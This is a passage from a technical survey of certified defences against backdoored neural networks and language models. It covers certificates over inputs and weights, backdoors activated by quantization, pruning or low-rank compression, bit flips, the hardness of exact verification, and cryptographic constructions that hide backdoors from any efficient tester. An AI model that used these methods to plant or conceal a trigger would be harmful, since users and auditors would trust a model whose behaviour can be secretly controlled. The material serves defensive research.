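Ghitu and Wicker certified the validity of an agent's requests to software tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the training set. For models trained on human preferences, they certified the stability of eight-token passages. In experiments with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is speed, because every voting model has to run for each answer.

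### The shared starting checkpoint

Each of these proofs assumes an honest training run. Weber and colleagues write that they "tacitly assume" the weights come from training on the dataset. Sun and colleagues give the defender full control of the training process. Pei and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who interfere with training or manipulate a trained model, and leave defences against poisoned models to future work.

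The certificate does not cover weight edits made after training, because it applies to $A(D, \theta_0)$ and the edited model is a different one. This holds even though the attacker has changed no training examples, so the distance $d(D, D')$ is zero and the attack is within any budget. TextGuard's proof, for example, requires a classifier whose training data are unchanged to come out identical, which TextGuard ensures by fixing the random seed. If an attacker edits that classifier's weights, it is no longer identical and the proof fails.

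If the edit was already in the downloaded checkpoint, the certificate remains true but loses most of its value. Replace $\theta_0$ with a tampered $\theta_0'$, and the statement becomes

$$g_{A(D',\,\theta_0')}(x) = g_{A(D,\,\theta_0')}(x).$$

Both sides of the equation now start from the tampered weights. The equation shows that poisoned data would not change the model's answer, but the attacker may have chosen that answer through the weights, whether or not the data is poisoned.

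Voting offers protection because an attacker who can change only a few training examples can corrupt only some of the models, but a backdoor in a shared checkpoint can corrupt all of them. Suppose a defender fine-tunes seven models from one backdoored checkpoint, each on a separate part of a clean dataset. Every model receives the whole input, so a single trigger word reaches all seven. BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning on clean data. If this backdoor survives in all seven models, they vote 7 to 0 for the attacker's answer, and the bound certifies that answer against three changes to the training set.

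TextGuard is less exposed, because only the classifier for the group containing "cf" receives it. The other six receive the same words as before, so the trigger can change at most one vote, whatever the weights are. That protection comes from dividing the input and has the limits of any input-space certificate. A backdoor that responds to a topic might be activated by words in several groups. The starting checkpoint could also make the classifiers wrong about a message with no added trigger.

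Pei and colleagues used BERT for every classifier in their experiments. A defender could instead start each classifier from a different checkpoint, all from unrelated publishers. By the same counting argument, $k$ tampered checkpoints could not overturn a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes. This works only if the checkpoints are independent, and many open models are derived from one another.

*FCert* (2024), a certified defence for classifiers that learn from a few examples, states the assumption most directly. It assumes that a trusted party trained and shared the underlying model and that no attacker has altered its parameters. It leaves compromised models to future work. Ghitu and Wicker mention weight poisoning as a way to compromise a model without changing the data, but their budget counts only changes to the training set.

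### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing, by He and colleagues, addresses the case that the other defences leave out, a suspect starting checkpoint, by adding noise to the checkpoint's weights. But its theorem assumes clean agreement on benign inputs (Assumption 1), and the rest of the proof only has to supply an ordinary input-space certificate. The theorem therefore does not show that adding noise to the weights removes a backdoor, which is what a user of a suspect checkpoint needs to know.

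The assumption could be defended by reading "benign" narrowly, but the theorem would then not cover the messages on which the backdoor acts. For example, if the trigger is a topic, messages on that topic would not count as benign, and the smoothed model could agree with the clean one on all other messages. A proof without the assumption would need some limit on how far the poisoned weights can be from the clean ones.

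The published results seem contradictory at first. For BERT on film reviews, the average certified radius was 34.87% of the tokens, or six to seven words in a typical sentence. RIPPLe's triggers are much shorter than that, yet its attack success rate was still 45.12%. The rates were 34.25% and 18.64% for two other attacks on BERT, and 26.82% for one attack on Llama 3 8B.

Part of the explanation is that an average doesn't show how many sentences have no protection. RIPPLe's trigger lowered the defended model's accuracy from 82.4% to 73.3%, so it changed the answer for at least 9.1% of the sentences. If the certificates are valid, the radius for those sentences was shorter than the trigger. The remaining sentences would need an average radius of only 38.4% to produce the published figure.

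The ASR also includes sentences for which the attacker's target was the right answer. These make up at least 18.4 of the 45.1 percentage points, if the ASR and the accuracy cover the same sentences. For other sentences, the model may have mistakenly given the target answer even without a trigger, and a certificate does not rule that out.

These experiments used backdoors created through training, so the results may not carry over to direct edits. The defence adds noise to the layers nearest the output, while BadEdit worked across a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL. The noise might still disturb a rank-one edit, whose detector relies on a close match with the trigger's key. Nobody appears to have published a test of Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing on a directly edited checkpoint. Ghitu and Wicker list the defence among earlier certified defences, but their own work deals only with poisoned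 data.

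## Certificates over the weights themselves

A parameter-space certificate limits changes to the weights themselves, however they came about. For an input $x$ and an edit size $\varepsilon$, it is the statement

$$\text{for every } \theta' \text{ with } \|\theta' - \theta\| \le \varepsilon: \quad g_{\theta'}(x) = g_{\theta}(x).$$

A certificate over the weights keeps the input $x$ fixed and lets the weights vary. It covers every edit up to size $\varepsilon$, whether the attacker found it with gradients, a formula or a language model. For $x$, it amounts to clean agreement, the premise that input-space certificates lack.

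### Early bounds

An edit can be measured by the largest change to any single weight. The final layer is easy to analyse under this measure. It multiplies a vector $z$ by a matrix to get one score for each possible answer. If each weight may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the attacker does the most damage by using every weight to raise the runner-up's score and lower the winner's, which shrinks the gap between them by $2\varepsilon\|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) proved this bound in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* and extended it to earlier layers. For an earlier layer, the bound multiplies the norms of all the later matrices, as if each amplified the change as much as it could, so it can be very pessimistic in a deep network.

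Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, had earlier computed such bounds numerically. They enclosed each neuron's response between two straight lines, carried these limits forward to the scores, and searched for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the right answer must stay ahead. They also compared the certified sizes with those of a real attack, which edits one layer so that chosen images get wrong labels and other images keep theirs. These are the results for a 10-layer classifier of handwritten digits:

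| Edited layer | Certified size | Size of the attack's edit | Attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,850 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 173 |
| 10 (final) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |

The certified size falls about 4,000-fold from layer 10 to layer 7, while the attack's edit shrinks by only 42%. Most of the fall therefore comes from the bound getting looser with every layer it passes through, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. They also conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but only the modest trend in the attack's edits supports that.

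Weng and colleagues also used their bounds to limit how far each weight could move when rounding a network to fewer bits, which improved test accuracy on one dataset by around 10%. The method is a good guide to rounding but not a guarantee, because they usually set the limit at the median certified size over 100 training images, and a change of that size is outside the certificate for about half of them.

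### The smallest edit that produces a chosen output

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (Evans and Tanner, 2026, ICML) derives an exact answer for edits to a single layer. It measures an edit by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose the layer has the matrix $W$ and receives the vector $z$ when the model reads the input $x$. Let $d$ be the change in the layer's output that would make the rest of the network produce the chosen scores. The edit $\Delta W$ has to satisfy $\Delta W z = d$, and every solution has the form

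$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2} + Q, \qquad Qz = 0.$$

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up, and the smallest solution has $Q = 0$:

$$\Delta W^* = \frac{d\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \|\Delta W^*\| = \frac{\|d\|}{\|z\|}.$$

This rank-one edit is ROME's formula with $C$ equal to the identity matrix. In the earlier two-dimensional example with $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, ROME's edit is 24% larger than this minimum because it is chosen to leave ordinary keys almost undisturbed.

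If the edit must change the outputs for several inputs, its rank is at most the number of those inputs. A backdoor has to work on many triggered inputs, but if the trigger produces nearly the same key in all of them, an edit close to rank one can be enough.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. The predicted minimum edit size was between 0.104 and 0.421, depending on the layer. They then trained each layer separately to flip the answer for one point while keeping the edit small. No successful edit was smaller than the prediction, and the closest was 6% above it.

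The theorem assumes that the part of the network after the edited layer is locally invertible, so that one can solve for $d$ from the chosen scores. The test network satisfied this by design, but transformers generally do not. The minimum also applies only to the scores Evans and Tanner chose, which lower the winner and raise the runner-up by equal amounts. In an early layer, other scores might flip the answer with a smaller edit, so the exact formula does not certify against every flip.

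### A bound for edits anywhere in the model

Their more general bound is such a certificate. It needs two numbers. The margin $\gamma$ is the lead of the right answer's score over the next best. The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how fast the whole vector of scores $h$ can change as the weights change:

$$\|h_{\theta'}(x) - h_{\theta}(x)\| \le L\,\|\theta' - \theta\|.$$

To flip the answer, an edit has to lower the winner's score by some amount $a$ and raise a rival's by some amount $b$, with $a + b \ge \gamma$. Since $a^2 + b^2$ is at least $(a+b)^2/2$, the vector of scores must move by at least $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$. Any edit that flips the answer therefore satisfies

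$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\theta' - \theta\|,$$

and no edit smaller than $\gamma/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can do it. This holds for any architecture and for edits spread over many layers. That matters because an attacker who may change more layers never needs a larger edit in total, and often needs a smaller one.

In the final layer $L$ is simply the length of $z$. Suppose that $z$ has length 50 and that a language model's top token leads the runner-up by 5, which makes it about 148 times as likely. The threshold is

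$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2} \times 50} \approx 0.071.$$

An edit of exactly this size closes the gap. It moves the winner's row of the matrix by 0.05 against the direction of $z$ and the runner-up's row by 0.05 along it, so the lead shrinks by $2 \times 0.05 \times 50 = 5$. If the matrix has size 100, the edit is 0.07% of that. In Phi-2, whose internal vectors have 2,560 entries, it would change 5,120 numbers by about 0.001 each.

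For a whole network, Evans and Tanner estimate $L$ from the derivatives of the scores at the current weights. This gives the rate of change for very small edits, but the theorem needs a rate that holds all the way to the edited weights, and the rate may be higher along the way. They use the phrase "provable compression thresholds" in their abstract, but a threshold based on an estimated $L$ is not strictly proven. The final-layer calculation avoids this problem because the scores depend linearly on that layer's weights.

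### Attack sizes and the limits of a size limit

Papers on attacks against language models mostly report how many parameters changed, which cannot be compared with a threshold on the edit's size, such as 0.071. Tanveer's edit of Phi-2 changed about 5,600 parameters. If each moved by 0.001, the edit would have size 0.075, just above the threshold in the example. If each moved by 0.1, it would have size 7.5, about a hundred times the threshold. Sizes can be compared for the image attacks in Weng and colleagues' experiments, where the edits were between about 3 and 21,000 times the certified size across four datasets and four layers.

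Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint can change the weights by any amount, so a certificate that assumes a limit on the change helps only when something else enforces that limit, such as a known rounding step or a chip's tolerance. The certificate therefore needs the clean weights, or at least a trustworthy limit on how far the deployed weights are from them.

The bound also holds only for the input used to compute it. A backdoor edit is designed to have almost no effect on the untriggered message, so the model may give the same answer to that message even under edits far larger than the bound allows. The triggered message has its own margin and $L$, which a defender cannot compute without knowing the trigger.

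An input-space certificate could in principle fill this gap. If a parameter-space certificate shows clean agreement at $x$, and the deployed model has a certified radius of two tokens there, no edit within the size limit can make a one- or two-token trigger work on that message. With a smoothed model, the defender would have to show that the vote survives, for example by certifying enough of the shortened copies individually to guarantee a majority. Because the certified sizes are so small, this would protect more against slight disturbances of the weights than against a deliberate edit.

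### Backdoors that compression activates

The owner of a model can calculate how much compression changes its weights. Quantization rounds weights to fewer bits, pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and low-rank approximation keeps only the strongest directions of a matrix. By 2021, researchers had shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor that stays dormant until the user quantizes or prunes the model. Evans and Tanner extended this kind of attack to low-rank approximation and extended the pruning attack to language models.

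The attacker uses malicious fine-tuning to train the model to answer triggered inputs correctly at full precision and wrongly after compression. The backdoor acts only when the trigger is present and the model has been compressed. The rank of a matrix in the table is the number of independent directions it keeps.

| Model and task | Compression | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR before → after |
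|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs in 10 classes | Final layer, rank 10 to 8 | 93.7% → 93.3% | 10.0% → 98.4% |
| ResNet18, photographs in 200 classes | Final layer, rank 200 to 190 | 58.3% → 57.2% | 0.7% → 99.4% |
| ResNet18, photographs in 10 classes | Rounding to 8 bits | 92.6% → 92.3% | 24.4% → 99.6% |
| RoBERTa, questions about a text | Pruning 5% of weights | 76.3% → 76.3% | 1.0% → 99.7% |
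| Phi-2, questions about a text | Final layer, rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 84.0% → 77.5% | 45.5% → 86.0% |
| Phi-2, questions about a text | Second feed-forward matrix in every layer, rank 2,560 to 2,000 | 87.5% → 55.0% | 14.0% → 99.5% |

The image results are clear, but those for language models are weaker. The Phi-2 backdoor in the final layer already worked almost half the time before compression. The version spread over all layers was better hidden, but compression lowered the model's clean accuracy by 32.5 points. An ordinary backdoored Phi-2 in the same experiment lost no clean accuracy under the same compression, so a user who expected similar performance would notice the difference. The RoBERTa result looks much stronger, but the paper reports the same figures, including the standard deviations, for pruning and for low-rank approximation. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

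### How cutting one direction exposes the backdoor

For the final layer, the effect of a low-rank approximation has an exact formula. Write the matrix as a sum of directions, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, ordered from the strongest to the weakest. Keeping only the first $k$ lowers the margin by

$$s_k = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\,(\delta^\top u_i)(v_i^\top z),$$

where $\delta^\top$ takes the difference between the winner's score and the runner-up's. The answer flips if $s_k$ is larger than the margin.

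Evans and Tanner calculated both numbers for a backdoored ResNet18 with ten classes. A clean image had a margin of 19.24, and removing the weakest of the ten directions lowered it by 4.34. A triggered image had a margin of 8.21, and removing the same direction lowered it by 16.74, to −8.53. So at full precision the weakest direction contributed enough to cancel the backdoor, and compression removed that contribution.

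### Where a compression threshold lies

Evans and Tanner also applied the general bound to a single image and a ResNet18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. The image had a margin of 2.55 at full precision, and the estimated $L$ was about 564, so the answer should stay the same under any weight change smaller than 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is within that limit, and the margin stayed at 2.55. The answer was still right at 16% pruning, when the change was 0.0726, and flipped at 17%, when the change was 0.0914. The bound is therefore conservative by a factor of more than 20 for this image.

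For Phi-2 they replaced the exact formula with a derivative-based approximation, which they describe as a tool for sensitivity analysis and not a formal certificate. It suggested that compression down to about rank 1,900 would leave the outputs of their validation samples unchanged, while the general bound gave a more cautious 2,100. Later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. The approximation comes from a theorem about a single layer, so it would be unsafe to treat 1,900 as a limit for compressing the whole model. Compressing every layer to rank 2,000 was enough to activate the backdoor (last row of the table).

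An owner who has already chosen a compression method can run the compressed model to see how it handles a given input, and doesn't need a bound for that. A bound is more useful for methods that nobody has tried yet.

### Quantized language models

*AGENTQ* (2026) points out that current software lets a user load a language model in 4 or 8 bits by setting a single option. Rounding with a step of $s$ replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of $s$, so all the values in an interval of width $s$ become the same. An enormous number of full-precision models therefore round to the same model. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can choose a full-precision model that behaves well but becomes malicious when rounded. According to *AGENTQ*, which deals with models that use tools, earlier studies of these attacks had covered only classification and free text.

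*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes circumstances that favour the attacker. Security testers examine the model at full precision, the user quantizes it afterwards, and any bad behaviour looks like an ordinary weakness of a small model. An insider may know which quantization method the organisation will use, but an outsider who publishes on a public hub has to target the common defaults.

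The general bound offers little help here, because small changes to many weights add up. Take a model with 100 million weights and a rounding step of 0.01. No weight moves by more than 0.005, but the whole edit can have a size of

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{100{,}000{,}000} = 50,$$

about 700 times the threshold of 0.071 from the worked example. Anyone who tests or certifies a model should therefore do so on the rounded version that will actually run. Publishers can't easily do this for every format their users might choose. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair for language models that may carry such a backdoor.

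### Flipped bits in memory

Bit-flip attacks change the weights after the model has loaded, and radiation or faulty hardware can do the same by accident. A certificate computed from the stored file then no longer describes the model that is running.

The number of flipped bits is a poor measure of the size of the edit. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer format with a step of 0.01, flipping the top bit moves the weight by 1.28, which is 18 times the threshold in the example, while flipping the lowest bit moves it by only 0.01. A limit on Euclidean size that allowed for the worst flip would be far too large to certify, so a guarantee against a few arbitrary bit flips would have to treat them as a separate kind of change.

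### Why exact verification gets harder when the weights vary

All the bounds above are sufficient conditions, so an edit that exceeds the threshold may or may not flip the answer. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is to decide this exactly.

ReLU neurons pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. In a ReLU network with fixed weights, specifying which neurons are active reduces the search for an input with an unsafe output to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. Deciding whether such an input exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check with the right hint, in this case the list of active neurons. Deciding whether all inputs are safe is in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check in the same way. NP and co-NP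 form the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

If the weights may vary as well, each layer multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown activation, and the equations are no longer linear. Wurm asks two questions about a set $\mathcal{W}$ of possible weights, a set $A$ of inputs and a region $B$ of outputs:

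$$\exists\,\theta \in \mathcal{W}\;\exists\,x \in A:\; N_\theta(x) \in B, \qquad\qquad \forall\,\theta \in \mathcal{W}\;\forall\,x \in A:\; N_\theta(x) \in B.$$

The left-hand question is the attacker's when $B$ is the unsafe region, and the right-hand question is the certifier's when $B$ is the safe region. Wurm proved that the attacker's question is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), meaning it is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and most theorists believe it is larger. The certifier's question is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ, when the network uses ReLU neurons.

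The proof builds networks whose weights encode equations of the forms $a + b = c$ and $ab = 1$. Suppose a network reaches the unsafe region only if two of its weights satisfy $ab = 1$ and $b + b = a$. The only positive solution is $a = \sqrt{2}$, $b = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the network fails only at irrational weights. By contrast, a solvable system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients always has a rational solution short enough to write down and check.

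The result holds even for networks whose neurons only pass on the sum of their inputs. With fixed weights, such a network is a single linear map, and every verification problem that researchers had previously classified for it has an efficient algorithm. The problem stays equally hard when each weight may vary only within a range that shrinks as the network grows. Exact verifiers usually translate a network into a mixed-integer linear program. Wurm concludes that no such translation of reasonable size can handle varying weights unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

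The proof relies on the network using some weights in two places. Wurm gives convolutional layers as an example of this, and a transformer also applies the same matrices at every position in the text. The complexity is still open for networks that use each weight once, and for faults in a single weight. The theorems do not cover transformers directly, because softmax is not piecewise linear.

Because a stored weight can take only finitely many values, someone can include the altered values in the hint and then verify the network as before. This puts the attacker's question back in NP. Wurm uses the same argument for repair, the problem of making a network safe by changing at most $k$ weights. Repair is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the new values must lie on a finite grid, and in a class above ∃ℝ if they may be any real numbers. For a model with billions of weights, though,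 even a problem in NP can be infeasible to solve in practice.

### Searching for a trigger

Detecting a backdoor in a model with fixed weights is a different problem. Wurm considers a trigger $\tau$ that overwrites certain positions of the input with values from a finite list, and asks

$$\exists\,\tau\;\forall\,x \in A: \quad \text{the network gives the attacker's answer on } x \text{ with } \tau \text{ in place}.$$

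This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of "there is … for every …" questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token triggers, and checking each one is a separate problem that covers every possible input. Wurm proved that no method can always decide the problem with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

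Some detectors avoid searching a finite list of triggers by treating the trigger as a set of continuous numbers and optimizing it with gradients. Wurm shows that this changes the problem, because the search can find values that no real trigger can have. In one small example, the trigger is a single value that must be 0 or 1, and neither produces the attacker's answer, but ½ produces it on every input. A continuous search would therefore report a backdoor in a clean network. Wurm suggests this may be one reason such detectors sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

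The formal question also differs from what an auditor wants to know. It requires the trigger to work on every input, so a backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% would not count. A "yes" also does not show that anyone planted the trigger, since a clean model may have one by accident.

### What worst-case hardness implies

Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, these theorems rule out a method that is both correct and fast on every network. They don't show that any particular model is hard to verify. The hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas or systems of equations, and one could hope that they are rare cases that a little random noise in the weights would make easy to verify.

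Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty in general. The proof uses logical formulas with $m$ clauses in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. It turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer whose largest output is at least $m/60$ above a threshold in one case and at least $m/60$ below it in the other. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, to every weight changes the safe-or-unsafe verdict with probability at most $e^{-m/8}$. A verifier that was exact and fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all problems in NP. Soltanalian stresses that the result does not show how hard typical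 trained networks are to verify.

The proof also contains a parameter-space certificate that holds for all inputs at once. For the networks in the construction,

$$\sup_x |h_{\theta'}(x) - h_\theta(x)| \le \sum_q c_q\,|\theta'_q - \theta_q|,$$

where $c_q$ limits the influence of weight $q$. In a numerical test, Soltanalian enlarged a network from 113 to 14,337 weights. When the safety margin grew in proportion, the certificate tolerated about the same noise per weight throughout. When the margin stayed fixed, the tolerable noise fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085. A language model's lead for its top token has no reason to grow in proportion to its number of weights, so this kind of bound is likely to become very weak at that scale.

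Hardness results don't affect methods that are allowed to return "don't know", such as Evans and Tanner's bound. A defender with a reference checkpoint can still find every altered weight by comparing the two files. Hardness results also don't give an attacker a way to build a backdoor that is hard to find. That requires a construction that defeats efficient detectors on the particular models it produces, and designing one is a problem in cryptography.

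## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Wurm's theorems concern the hardest networks that exist and leave open whether an attacker can produce hard cases on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can do so for some kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer. In their example, a bank orders a model that approves or rejects loans, and the company keeps a secret method for slightly altering any application so that the model approves it.

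### Two kinds of tester

Let $h$ be a classifier from an honest training procedure, with the two classes written as $-1$ and $1$. The attacker runs a different procedure, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ such that

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \gamma.$$

Most attacks on language models use a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. With these backdoors, the change that acts as the trigger may depend on the input, and computing it may require the key.

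The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester $A$ reaches the verdict "backdoored" about equally often on honest and backdoored models:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. A tester is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in $n$. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$.

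Black-box undetectability concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, while white-box undetectability concerns one who has the architecture, every weight and the training data. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a white-box tester can also run every black-box test, so a backdoor is harder to hide from a white-box tester. Neither tester has a clean copy of the model being tested.

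### A backdoor behind a digital signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making a valid one requires the secret key. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

The attacker adds a signature check alongside the original classifier $h$. The check reads the input as three parts, which are the main content $w$, one bit $y$ and a block $\sigma$ of $n$ bits:

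$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To force an answer, the attacker sets $y$, signs the pair $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits, which could be the least significant digits of the numbers in a loan application.

Any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ contains a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. The construction is therefore black-box undetectable for any classifier with long enough inputs. Seeing many triggered inputs also doesn't help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. By contrast, anyone who has seen a trigger such as "cf" can reuse it.

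A tester who reads the weights still cannot produce a triggered input, but may recognise the signature check, which the proof does not rule out.

Fine-tuning may not remove the check. On ordinary inputs it always outputs "invalid", so with a suitable activation function the gradients of its weights are zero and training does not change them. The researchers also proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to one weight affects at most one copy and never changes the vote, so every derivative is zero. However, the three identical copies would look odd to anyone who inspected the weights.

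### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The honest procedure draws each vector $g_i$ from a normal distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, fixes them, and trains only the output weights $w_i$.

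The attacker follows this procedure exactly, with the customer's own data, except when drawing the $g_i$. The attacker first picks a secret vector $u$ and then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, u\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $u$ to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, so

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + u\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

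For instance, if $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1 and $\langle g_i, u\rangle$ is 3.5, the cosine goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Every term of the sum changes sign, so the answer flips unless $x$ was almost exactly on the boundary between the classes.

Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers expect those problems to be hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor from the weights and training data. Proof that the company ran the agreed training code on the agreed data would help the bank only if it also covered the random numbers. The drawback for the attacker is that the change is always the same, so anyone who obtains an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other and get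 $u$.

These guarantees are asymptotic. For inputs with $d$ numbers, the secret vector can have as few as $d^{1/c}$ nonzero entries and length $2d^{1/(2c)}$, for any constant $c$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $c = 4$, that is ten entries and a length of about 6.3. But the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only ten dimensions, which is easy to solve, so the proof gives no guarantee at that size. An attacker who wants real security has to change more of the input.

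A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It hides a sparse direction in which the random weights vary more than they should, and relies on the hardness of the planted clique problem.

### The argument about certifying robustness

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. Their argument needs two premises:

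1. An honest training procedure produces robust classifiers, in which no change of size up to $\gamma$ alters the answer.
2. An undetectable backdoor exists for that procedure, and its changes have size at most $\gamma$.

It follows that some classifier is indistinguishable from a robust one although every input has an adversarial neighbour. Now suppose that someone also has a certifier with these properties:

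3. It is efficient and never certifies a classifier that isn't robust.
4. It certifies a fair share of the honest classifiers, say 90%.

Such a certifier could serve as a tester. It would accept 90% of the honest models and none of the backdoored ones, which contradicts undetectability. So if premises 1 and 2 hold, no certifier has both properties 3 and 4 for that training procedure.

A sound certifier's proofs remain correct, but the attack makes the certifier useless on these models. It will not certify the backdoored classifier. The argument implies that it must also fail to certify almost every honest classifier from that procedure, because it cannot distinguish honest classifiers from the backdoored one.

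Randomized smoothing avoids the conflict because it replaces the classifier with a vote and certifies the vote, which can be robust even when the backbone isn't. If the certified radius at $x$ is at least $\gamma$, with both measured in the same way, the attacker's change to $x$ no longer works on the smoothed model. If the backdoor makes the vote fragile, the radius is smaller. An attacker could put a signature check after the vote, but the deployed system would no longer be the smoothed model that the certificate covers.

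Premise 1 is also somewhat doubtful in the white-box case. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that natural adversarial examples need changes of about $\sqrt d$, which is 100 in the example above, and that the backdoor needs far smaller ones. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the attacker in the random-features construction. If that person can find adversarial neighbours as close as the attacker's, then the honest models must have them too, since otherwise the search would distinguish the two kinds of model. The honest models would then not be robust at that distance, and the impossibility argument would not apply. The signature construction doesn't have this problem, because it works with any training procedure, but it rules out only certifiers that treat the model as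 a black box.

### Deeper networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences beyond set factors. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

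The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$, and draws the first matrix $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. The inputs $x$ and $x + z$ then produce nearly the same output although they differ in every coordinate. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. An attacker could use the backdoor to make a matching system treat two very different inputs as the same.

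Their backdoor is undetectable in a stronger sense, because even a tester with unlimited computing time gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Such a tester could find $z$ by trying every possibility, but honest random matrices also have vectors that they send almost to zero, so finding one doesn't show that a matrix has a backdoor. If lattice problems are hard, it is infeasible without the key to find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the key gives. However, the advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. With $m = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is around 0.1, and the researchers show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of that order.

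Language models do not meet these conditions. The proof requires the random matrix to stay fixed after it is drawn, but training changes a language model's embeddings and first-layer weights.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) covers networks trained by any method, but only if the developer obfuscates them before release. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code is very hard to understand. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient tester can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just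 before obfuscating it.

The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, a function that stretches $\lambda$ random bits into $2\lambda$ bits that look random. The attacker picks a secret $s^*$ and stores the value $G(s^*)$ in the circuit. The backdoor activates when a designated part $r$ of the input satisfies

$$G(r) = G(s^*).$$

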